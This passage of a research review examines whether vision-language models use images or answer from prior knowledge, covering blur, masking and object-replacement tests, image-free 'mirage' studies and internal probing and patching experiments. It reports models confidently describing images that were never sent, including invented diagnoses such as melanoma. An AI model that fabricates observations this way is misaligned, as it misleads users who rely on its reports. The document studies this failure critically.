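Other results are harder to explain by a habit of answering "no". Zhou and colleagues describe a question from MMStar about what some cows are eating. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the stereotypical answer, "hay", for the clear picture and at every level of blur, although the labelled answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what it claimed to see to the general association between cows and hay.

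HallusionBench separates questions that need the picture from those where the picture only supplements general knowledge. For both Qwen models, the accuracy of unchanged answers fell faster on the questions that needed the picture. We would expect this if many unchanged answers to the other questions came from general knowledge that was correct anyway.

Covering parts of the picture had a similar effect to blurring it. Zhou and colleagues divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and turned 25%, then 50%, then 75% of the squares grey. Between 48% and 65% of the answers stayed the same throughout, and between 58% and 77% of those were correct. The last version still shows a quarter of the scene in scattered squares, so these answers have more visual support than those that did not change under the strongest blur. A blur with a fixed width in pixels also damages a small picture more than a large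 one.

### Replacing the object

Replacing an object removes evidence for the old answer and also adds evidence against it. Lan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the six models they tested this way. Every question is about an object that was in the original picture.

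| Model | Original picture | Shaped mask | Black rectangle | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Masking and replacement give quite different impressions of the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B was the least sensitive of the six models to masking, since it still reported 84% of the objects as present when a rectangle covered them. When something else appeared in the object's place, that share fell to 34%, the second-lowest of the six. A plausible explanation is that the model inferred hidden objects from their surroundings, but usually not when the image contradicted the inference. This is a reasonable way to use an image, but a masking test alone would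 count it as a failure.

LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. Its "yes" answers fell only from 71% to 63% when a different, visible object replaced the black rectangle.

The errors after replacement are also much more common than ordinary false alarms. On POPE questions about objects that were never in the picture, these six models wrongly answered "yes" between 1% and 12% of the time when "unknown" was also an allowed answer. The rest of the scene probably accounts for much of the gap, because the replaced object had belonged there. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes removing objects from photographs and filling in the background to exclude cases where a model still "detects" the missing object from context alone.

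The replacement test has only 117 pictures, so each percentage in the last column of the table has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. The differences between Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B are not meaningful with so few pictures. The overall finding is more reliable, since even the lowest percentage corresponds to about 32 wrong answers.

These tests depend on the quality of the edits. Lan and colleagues kept only pictures with a single, clearly identifiable target, discarded failed edits and checked the rest by hand. This makes it less likely that a "yes" was correct because a second copy of the object or an obvious piece of the original was still visible, but subtler traces may remain. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports that filled-in regions can look convincing to people and still cause a captioning model to name the wrong object or attribute.

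Such artefacts could bias the result in either direction. Leftover texture from the glove might keep a model answering "yes", while a general loss of quality might push it towards "no". *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by running the picture through the same editing program with instructions to preserve its content. Any change in the answer must then come from the editing process itself. The same control on the POPE replacements would show how many of the switches to "no" were responses to the new object.

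Scoring each pair of pictures together would also help. In *BEAF* (2024), an earlier benchmark, models answer the same question before and after a manipulation such as removing an object, and a pair counts as "true understanding" only when both answers are correct. Both models in the table score nearly perfectly on the original pictures, but if the table's figures cover the same pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B would meet this standard on about 65% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 34% and 37%.

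The replacement changed the models' probabilities even where it did not change the answer. In an open-ended version of the task, Lan and colleagues asked for a list of likely objects and ranked every token by its probability of starting the reply. The median rank of the original object's first token fell from 85th to 458th after the replacement. This measure is crude, because a list can begin with a different object or an article, but it suggests that the replacement affected what the models were likely to write.

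### Removing an expected part

Most of the models in these tests are small and open. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They edited pictures of familiar objects to remove an essential part, such as the engines from an aeroplane, and people checked each of the 118 edited pictures. The models then chose one of three statements: the part is clearly visible, it is visible but hard to see, or it is not visible.

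With this wording, unlike in the masking tests, a model cannot correctly infer "yes" from the surroundings. If the question were whether the aeroplane has engines, "yes" would be reasonable even after they were erased, because an aeroplane almost certainly has them. But the question is whether the engines can be seen, so "yes" is wrong once they have been erased, whatever the rest of the image shows.

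The models correctly chose "not visible" for 44% to 75% of the edited pictures. On the originals, they correctly said the part was visible at least 93% of the time. This does not prove that they saw the part, because a model that always assumed it was there would score 100% on the originals.

The middle option, "hard to see", complicates the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest share of correct answers, 44%, but it also chose "clearly visible" for the missing part least often, in 16% of cases. It chose "hard to see" in the other 40%. Qwen 3.5 Flash was correct slightly more often, in 48% of cases, but chose "clearly visible" in the other 52%. Claude's errors therefore look more like uncertainty than Qwen's, which look like confident reports of something that was not there.

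Guo and colleagues use the test to show that the problem exists, not to rank models, which is a sensible limit given the small sample. Some of the parts are also hard to find. OWLv2, a program built to detect named objects, recognised the part in only 47% of the original pictures at its default setting. But difficulty alone does not explain why a model would report a missing part as clearly visible.

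A model can fail to recognise that part of an object is missing even after zooming in on the right place. In one example, a model that could crop the picture before answering correctly enlarged the tail of an aeroplane whose horizontal stabiliser was missing. The crop showed no stabiliser, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off, although it also had the full picture.

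## How well do models score without any image?

How much accuracy a VLM keeps without the image depends largely on the questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the text of six benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. But when Lan and colleagues withheld the images of POPE from seven open models, accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, close to chance. The questions probably explain most of this gap, because the wording of a POPE question gives almost no clue to the answer.

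### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues first tested whether models notice that an image is missing. Their test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions about pictures, with no pictures attached, divided equally among 20 categories such as X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call a response a mirage if it describes visual content that doesn't exist, without expressing doubt or saying that it is assuming an image.

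The recent models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. The paper charts each model's rate. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the study, gives rates of 43% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5.1.

The invented details were often specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Each listed the structures that a slide of that tissue would show. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number of a Texas licence plate.

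Asadi and colleagues added an instruction, of a kind common in benchmark testing, telling the model that it was a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. This raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction implies that there is visual evidence, so the higher rate partly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise. Adding a line that said the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interface, but the attachment line removed most of this difference.

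Asadi and colleagues also used the attachment line in a medical test, asking Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of non-existent image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole. The model named a disease much more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an upload fails without warning, a user could receive such a diagnosis without knowing that the model never had the picture.

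The measured rate includes responses that don't fit the definition of a mirage. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other response counted as a mirage. If a model answered only "Mars" to a question about a planet, that would count, although it describes nothing. The rate therefore shows how often a model answers without mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty, but not how it would treat a real image.

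This also weakens the commentary's argument that the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 is direct evidence that stronger language abilities make it easier to bypass images. Different training on when to decline a question could produce the same jump.

Later work suggests the problem is widespread. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples. Its test also includes unrelated, blank and noisy images, so the rates are not directly comparable with those on Phantom-0.

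### Benchmark accuracy without images

Phantom-0 has no correct answers, so Asadi and colleagues used existing benchmarks to measure accuracy. Three were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medicine). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two video benchmarks. They calculated each model's raw no-image share, without correcting for guessing. The benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

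Other numbers in the same paper suggest a smaller effect. Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. These counts imply that accuracy without images was between 47% and 75% of accuracy with images, and 63% on average. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them. Images therefore added 37 percentage points, which contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model and benchmark. Different runs or settings may explain the mismatch.

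The 99% figure probably belongs to VQA-RAD, because the counts for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM are too low for either to average 99%, even if the fourth model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost no accuracy. A share of 99% means the X-rays and scans added almost nothing to the models' scores. This could be because the questions give away the answers or because the models read the images badly.

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer medical benchmark questions from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a private test set, it ranked above every commercial VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of someone who had examined the X-ray.

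The comparison is unequal because the small model was trained on questions from the same benchmark. It still shows that patterns in the questions and options are enough for a top score, though not that the small model has more radiology knowledge. A high rank on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

Accuracy without images also depends on the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned patterns from the benchmark during training. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with this prompt in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

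Asadi and colleagues infer that models work in a different mode when they behave as though an image exists. That is possible, but the added sentence also included instructions to guess and to write reasons, and either instruction could change the model's answers. Whatever the cause, developers who screen out guessable questions by asking a model to guess may miss some that it can answer when nobody mentions the missing image.

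### Why accuracy falls to chance on POPE

The highest accuracy that anyone could reach from the text alone depends on how strongly the text predicts the answer. If $P(t)$ is the share of items with text $t$, including any options, and $P(a \mid t)$ is the probability that answer $a$ is correct given that text, the limit is:

$$A_{\text{text}} = \sum_t P(t)\,\max_a P(a \mid t)$$

On POPE, "yes" is correct for half of the questions. If this also holds for each object separately, a model without the image can't expect to score above 50%, whatever it knows. But a medical question may include the patient's age, symptoms and history, which could make one of five diagnoses correct 70% of the time. Everyday multiple-choice questions can also give clues. For example, if a question asks what a player on a tennis court is holding, "racket" is more likely to be correct than "violin".

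The table compares no-image shares before and after subtracting the score expected from guessing, using Lan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-32B and the counts from Asadi and colleagues. A-OKVQA is a multiple-choice benchmark that requires general knowledge.

| Benchmark | Model | Guessing | With images | Without images | Raw share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
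| POPE | Qwen3-VL-32B | 50% | 96% | 50% | 52% | 0% |
| MME | Qwen3-VL-32B | 50% | 92% | 54% | 59% | 10% |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL-32B | 25% | 90% | 51% | 57% | 40% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25% | 76% | 48% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 66% | 44% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 78% | 38% | 49% | 31% |

The raw shares range from 49% to 67%, but the corrected shares range from 0% to about 50%. The first three rows are for the same model, so the rise from 0% on POPE to 40% on A-OKVQA must come from differences between the benchmarks. The other six open models also beat guessing on A-OKVQA, with 38% to 48% accuracy without images. Differences between open and commercial models may account for some of the remaining variation, since the two groups were not tested on the same benchmarks.

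A model that always answers "no" on POPE would score 50%, so a chance score doesn't show that a model recognised the image was missing. Even with "unknown" as an option, six of the seven models Lan and colleagues tested never chose it without an image, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. These open models, too, usually answered without acknowledging that the image was missing. Doing so didn't raise their accuracy on POPE, but it would have on a benchmark whose questions contain clues to the answers.

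### What blind accuracy says about a model that has the image

Accuracy without images, often called blind accuracy, doesn't show how a model reaches its answers when it has the image. The model might still use the image on questions it could have answered without it. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* therefore wrongly concludes that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of the models' performance.

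Readers have drawn different conclusions from the study. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, cites it as evidence that these systems are far from general intelligence. According to the unsigned commentary, the finding is about the quality of benchmarks, and judging the models' vision requires other tests. This second reading fits the benchmark results better, although the Phantom-0 results reveal a fault in the models. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

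Some of the best evidence that models use images comes from B-Clean, a method meant to repair the benchmarks. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. All three had answered each of these wrongly from the text alone, so a model that repeated its text-only answers would score zero. With the images, they scored between 67% and 73%.

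The models did much worse on MicroVQA. They scored between 15% and 23% with the images on the 240 questions that remained, while guessing among five options would give 20%. The images seem to have been little help. But the filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard, because it keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low scores don't mean that the models can't use microscope images in general.

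B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, but that share overstates how many the models could work out from text. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the time, so B-Clean would discard about half the questions in a benchmark that was impossible to solve without images. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

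A more direct test is to give the model an image that doesn't fit the question. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about object size, such as the height of a microwave in centimetres. A single ordinary photograph doesn't determine an object's size, so a model has to combine information about typical microwaves with clues in the picture. Answers within 10% of the true size counted as correct.

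On 331 questions about everyday scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% without any image. The best of the 12 open VLMs scored 30.8% with the photographs, and one person who saw the photographs scored 39.3%. General knowledge evidently helps a lot on this task. But ChatGPT 5.5 may know more about the sizes of objects than the open models do, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether those models used the photographs.

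Changing the input for a single model is more informative. In some versions of the photographs, Meivar and colleagues painted everything grey except either the object in the question or a different object from the same scene. The table shows accuracy for the two open models that did best with the original photographs.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 31% | 31% |
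| No image | 21% | 25% |
| Only the object in the question | 33% | 24% |
| Only a different object | 11% | 10% |
| Plain grey image | 10% | 5% |

In the first two rows, these models resemble those in the *Mirage* study, keeping 68% and 81% of their accuracy without the image. But when the picture showed only a different object, their accuracy fell to about half the text-only level or less. If they had ignored images, it would have stayed at the text-only level. The grey background cannot explain the drop, because accuracy was much higher on the same background when the right object was visible. Eight of the 12 models did reliably worse with the wrong object than with the right one.

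This doesn't prove that the models estimated the size of the wrong object, because a plain grey image did at least as much harm. The models may have stopped using their general knowledge when the picture didn't show the object in the question. The result with the grey image also shows that an empty picture is not the same as no picture, so blind scores from the two methods need to be interpreted separately.

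A model can rely on the image without measuring the object in it. When Meivar and colleagues enlarged the isolated object by 40%, none of the 12 models' median estimates changed. Together with the wrong-object result, this suggests that the models mainly recognise the object and recall its usual size, although an unchanged estimate is reasonable, since an object also looks larger when the camera is closer.

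### Looking for mirages inside the model

If a model gives the same answer with and without an image, the answer alone cannot show whether the image mattered. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference in the internal vectors of two open models instead, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information can be read from the vectors.

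A probe needs labelled examples, but nobody knows for certain which answers were mirages when an image was present. As a proxy, Ben-Levi and colleagues ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

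Neither label shows whether the model used the image. A model that used a normal chest X-ray might still give the same answer it would have guessed without the image, in much the same words. The non-mirage label depends only on the model's reply when it had no image. A successful probe may therefore detect questions on which the model would report a missing image, rather than questions on which it used one.

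To prevent the probes from relying on the topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times. They paired two versions of the same question, about the same image, that had received opposite labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs, using the vectors that pass from one layer of the decoder to the next, were right 57% to 75% of the time on individual benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the model's answers reached 45% to 67%. The probes did better in every comparison, but sometimes only slightly, as with Ovis on MedXpertQA (68% against 67%).

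Probes that used the difference between the vectors with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the label also comes from comparing the two runs. If the vectors from the run without the image include the model's statement that it cannot see one, the probe's input nearly contains the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores vision altogether. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Part of their case rests on a measure of how much the question's text helps the model, the Prior Harnessing Index:

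$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

Here $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ is the question and $Q_{\emptyset}$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about three times as probable. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less probable. Yet for nearly all of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers, GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image to answer.

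Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis because they did not test whether altering the internal vectors changed the answers. The negative index on VQA-RAD may help explain the 99% no-image share, which probably comes from this benchmark. If the benchmark's wording helps commercial models as little as it helped Ovis, the share may be high more because the models read medical images poorly than because the questions give away their answers.

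*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a different way of labelling, in which models are given blank images and wrong images, the latter from either the same field or an unrelated one. This avoids some of the uncertainty because the experimenter knows that the image cannot support an answer. Two automatic judges, which the researchers checked against human labels, classify each response as a mirage or not.

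## Is the visual evidence lost, or present but unused?

When a VLM gives the usual answer to an edited picture, its vision encoder may have lost the edited detail, or its language decoder may have received the detail without using it. For leg counts, the evidence points mainly to the decoder. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder output of a small open model, and it distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, but the model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged mammals.

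The evidence that encoders lose details is less direct. Loss probably matters most for details that are very small or that an encoder represents almost identically to their alternatives.

### What loss and non-use predict

The decoder has no access to the picture except through the vectors that the encoder produces. Call these vectors $E(x)$ for the original picture $x$ and $E(x')$ for the edited one. If they are identical, the probabilities of all answers to a question $q$ must be identical too:

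$$E(x) = E(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\cdot \mid x, q) = p(\cdot \mid x', q)$$

If the original and edited images produced identical vectors, no amount of training could make the decoder respond to the edit. In practice, two different images almost never do, so the loss of visual evidence is a matter of degree. The difference may still be too small, or too mixed up with other content, for a decoder to pick out.

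| Test | If the encoder lost the detail | If the decoder did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the encoder's output | It does little better than guessing | It finds the detail |
| Train the decoder and leave the encoder unchanged | Little improvement | Clear improvement |
| Compare the decoder's internal vectors for the original and edited pictures | Hardly any difference | A difference that has little effect on the answer |

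Both explanations can be partly right for the same image. The encoder may preserve the detail only weakly, and the decoder may then make little use of what remains.

### What a linear probe can show

Researchers usually test whether a detail survived with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal vector $h$ and converts it into a probability:

$$P(\text{five legs}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

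The experimenter fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to a set of labelled pictures, leaves the model unchanged, and then tests the probe on new pictures. High accuracy means the vector contains information that distinguishes four legs from five.

It does not mean that the model uses this information. Suppose (a made-up example) that $h$ has only two entries. One is 1 if the animal looks like a dog, and the other is 1 if it has an extra leg. A probe that puts all its weight on the leg entry would always be right. But suppose that the decoder computes its margin of "five" over "four" as $a \cdot h$, with $a = (-3, 0)$. Adding a leg changes $h$ by $\delta = (0, 1)$, so the margin changes by:

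$$a\cdot\delta = (-3)(0) + (0)(1) = 0$$

The decoder would answer "four" for every dog, even though the vector encodes the fifth leg. Real decoders are far more complicated, but they can also leave information unused.

Probes can mislead in other ways. A probe may succeed by detecting another feature that happens to accompany the label. It may also fail when the information is present but a weighted sum cannot extract it, so Zhang treats probe accuracy as a lower bound on what an encoder represents. A probe also has an advantage over the model because the experimenter trains it on thousands of examples of a single task.

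### Leg counts in the encoder's output

Vo and colleagues ran their probes on a version of LLaVA-OneVision whose decoder has 0.5 billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 of them and tested on 696. To find where the information might disappear, they trained separate probes on the encoder's output, the projected visual tokens and the decoder's last layer, averaging the vectors over all tokens. They repeated the test on pictures cropped to the legs and on abstract pictures of four or five rectangles. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every test.

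| Accuracy | Mammals, full picture | Mammals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Probe after the projection | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Probe on the decoder's last layer | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| The model's own answers | 50% | 42% | 66% |

The encoder evidently kept something that separates the two groups of mammals, but it is less certain that it kept the number of legs. As in VLMBias, Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw a normal animal and then edit the picture to add a leg. If the editing left faint traces, a probe could detect those instead of the number of legs, and cropping the picture would not remove them. This objection hardly applies to the rectangles, which are plain shapes, and the probe was almost perfect on them too.

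Vo and colleagues conclude that the decoder overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the model answered only 66% of the rectangle questions correctly, and those have no memorised answer. This small decoder apparently makes poor use of a count even when there is no familiar answer, and on animals the familiar answer reduces accuracy further.

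The cropped pictures fit this account. Removing the rest of the animal weakened the model's prior toward "four", which it answered for 78% of five-legged mammals, down from 99%. But the model still counted poorly, and its overall accuracy fell to 42%, less than it would have scored by always answering "four".

On the full pictures, probe accuracy drops from 95% to 91% and then 89%. Vo and colleagues interpret this as the language model gradually pulling the vectors towards the memorised answer. The results for the cropped pictures and the rectangles don't support this, because accuracy on both recovers in the decoder's last layer.

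### Detecting a blur is different from reading the answer

Zhang compared how well the image encoders in six models detect blurring with how often blurring changes the models' answers. From 200 pictures, half from POPE and half from MMVP, Zhang selected the 83 for which Qwen3-VL-8B had a VSI below 0.05. Linear probes on each model's encoder distinguished the blurred pictures from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' most probable next token on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures. Zhang concludes that the encoders register the change but a later stage fails to pass it on to the answer.

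The blur result is weaker evidence than the leg counts that models leave visual information unused. A probe can detect blur from a general loss of sharpness, without recovering whether the picture contains a spoon or anything else the question asks about. A model that detects some blur and still answers that there is a spoon may be responding reasonably.

The choice of pictures also explains part of the result. Zhang picked them because Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed, which almost guarantees that model's figure of 2%, or two pictures out of 83. The effect on the other five models is smaller, but the selection probably lowered their figures too, because models tend to be insensitive on the same items.

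Zhang also subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. The two measures have different baselines, since a probe that detected nothing would still score 0.50 by guessing, while a model that detected nothing would change none of its answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that only guessed would still produce a gap of 0.48, about two thirds of the 0.71 that Zhang reports.

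The probes were more accurate, at between 86% and 91%, on pictures where Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive to the blur. Zhang uses this to show that the probes were capable enough. It also means that the blur left a weaker signal in the encoders on pictures where the model was insensitive. Some of the insensitivity may therefore begin before the decoder, perhaps because the blurred region was small or had little detail to lose.

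### Following a count through the decoder

A decoder computes the next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt. The visual tokens and most of the question come earlier. In each layer, an attention step lets each position take in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Information about a fifth leg could therefore remain readable in the vectors of the visual tokens without reaching the last position. The probes that Vo and colleagues trained on the decoder's last layer could not show this, because they used the average of the vectors at all positions.

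Zhou and colleagues looked at the last position itself, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 decoder layers, numbered 0 to 35. For each layer, they trained a small neural network to predict a count from 1 to 9. This network serves the same purpose as a linear probe but is more flexible. The training pictures showed ordinary objects, and they kept only the 19,753 pictures in which the model had counted the objects correctly.

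They then applied these probes to the counterfactual images in VLMBias. They considered only images for which the model gave the familiar number, and only middle layers whose probes were at least 90% accurate on ordinary pictures. A probe in one of these layers gave the true count a probability above 50% for 49.8% of the images with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the familiar number.

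The late shift towards the familiar number arises partly because the probes were trained only on pictures that the model had counted correctly. For those pictures, the true count was also the model's answer, so a probe in a late layer may just detect the coming answer. The middle layers are more informative, because the probes there found a number that differed from the model's eventual answer.

Even so, the true count had to pass the threshold in only one of several layers, and the probe scores for individual pictures vary a lot between layers. It would help to know how often a number that is neither true nor familiar passes the same test. If the probe scored "six" highly nearly as often as "five" for pictures with an added fifth leg, the result would be mostly noise.

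The probes also leave half of the 3B model's failures unexplained. In these cases, the encoder may have lost the detail, the detail may not have reached the last position, or the probe may have missed it. Zhou and colleagues limited the pictures to the equivalent of 512 by 512 pixels, so some thin legs and small stars may have been hard to represent.

### When internal changes start to matter

To test whether internal changes affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues used the 197 VLMBias pairs on which the model had nearly always kept its originally correct answer after the edit made that answer wrong. Rewording the question made little difference. When they replaced "How many legs does this animal have?" with "Count the legs of this animal", the model kept its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

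For each pair $p$ and layer $l$, they computed a probe margin $s$, the probe's score for the edited count minus its score for the familiar one. The output margin $t$ is the same difference in the model's own scores. They then measured how much each margin changed from the original picture to the edited one:

$$u_{p,l} = s_{p,l}^{\text{edited}} - s_{p,l}^{\text{original}}, \qquad M_p = t_p^{\text{edited}} - t_p^{\text{original}}$$

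A positive $u$ means that the internal vector moved towards the edited count, and a positive $M$ means that the model's preference did. If the decoder acts on what the probe finds in a layer, pairs with a larger internal change should also have a larger output change. Zhou and colleagues estimated this relation with a regression:

$$M_p = a_{\text{topic}} + \beta_l\,\frac{u_{p,l}-\mu_l}{\sigma_l} + \varepsilon_{p,l}$$

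Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the internal changes in that layer. The term $a_{\text{topic}}$ allows for different averages on animals, flags and other subjects, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The slope $\beta_l$ is how much more the output margin changes when the internal change is one standard deviation larger.

How strongly an edit registered at the last position in the middle layers had little to do with how far the model's preference moved. The slope was only 0.123 for layers 12 to 23, but 0.876 for layers 24 to 35 (0.909 with the alternative wording).

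A strong relation at the end is unsurprising because the model computes its output directly from the last layer. The relation's late start is more interesting. But a noisy probe would also produce a weak slope, and the probes became much more accurate only after layer 16. The low slope for layers 12 to 23 may therefore partly reflect poor measurement in the first few of those layers.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar delay in two other models. A lasting positive relation began 71% of the way through the decoder in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 59% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 77% in LLaVA-v1.6-7B. The starting point varies too much to support a general rule about which layers matter, but it is past the midpoint in all three models.

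### Swapping the states of two pictures

To test whether the internal change causes the output change, which a regression cannot show, Zhou and colleagues transferred vectors between pictures. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both pictures in a pair and stored the vector at the last position after every layer. They ran the original picture again, replaced the last-position vector at one layer with the one from the edited picture, and let the remaining layers run. The table shows how far the margin moved towards the edited count on average. The final column divides each value by the value for the last layer.

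| Where the swap takes place | Change in margin | Share of the last-layer value |
|---|---|---|
| Just before layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
| Within layer 27, after the attention step | 0.227 | 75% |
| At the end of layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

Swaps in layers 4 to 10 had almost no effect. The largest increase came from the attention step in layer 27, which added 0.160 (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.233). The feed-forward step in the same layer added nothing measurable. This suggests that the attention step in layer 27 moves information about the edited count from earlier positions to the position where the answer forms.

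The effects are small. In the last row, the swap comes after the last layer and gives the model exactly the vector from which it would have answered about the edited picture, so 0.301 is the edit's entire average effect on the margin. Since $e^{0.301} \approx 1.35$, the edit typically makes the true count only about 35% more probable relative to the familiar one. If the familiar count is 100 times as probable as the true one before the edit, it is still about 74 times as probable afterwards.

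The experiment therefore shows where the picture's small influence on the answer enters. It does not show why a picture of a five-legged animal doesn't influence the answer much more, as it should, so it does not establish that the model discards the evidence at layer 27.

Early swaps may have had a weak effect because Zhou and colleagues replaced only the vector at the last position and kept the visual tokens from the original picture. Later attention steps could have brought the original count back in and undone the swap. Replacing the visual tokens as well would test whether the decoder's middle layers depend on what those tokens contain.

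All the swapping results come from one 3B model. The relation between internal and output changes also appears in the two 7B models, but nobody has shown that their answers depend on a similar jump in attention.

### Retraining the decoder alone

If the encoder had lost the edited details, training the decoder could not recover them. Zhou and colleagues trained the decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of original and edited pictures from VLMBias, then replaced the original model's layers with the trained ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2% as they replaced more. Most of the gain came from replacing between 14 and 20 layers at the end of the decoder, while replacing only middle layers gave 24.3% accuracy.

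They treat the location as approximate, because trained and untrained layers may not fit together well. The size of the gain matters more than the location for judging whether the visual evidence is lost. The gain came entirely from changes to the decoder, so the unchanged encoder must have been supplying enough information to distinguish many edited pictures from the originals.

The gain may overstate how well the model learned to count. The training set came from VLMBias itself, with 30 slightly altered copies of each picture, so the model could have memorised answers for particular pictures. But both pictures in a pair have the same question, so even a model that memorised the answers would need the encoder to distinguish the pictures.

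### Related work on unused evidence and steering

Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that a model can retain visual detail without using it to answer. They also cite *Pixels Versus Priors*, in which Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) used contrasting images to study how visual evidence competes with prior knowledge. Golovanevsky and colleagues also constructed directions for activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a vector to a model's internal states to shift its output one way or another.

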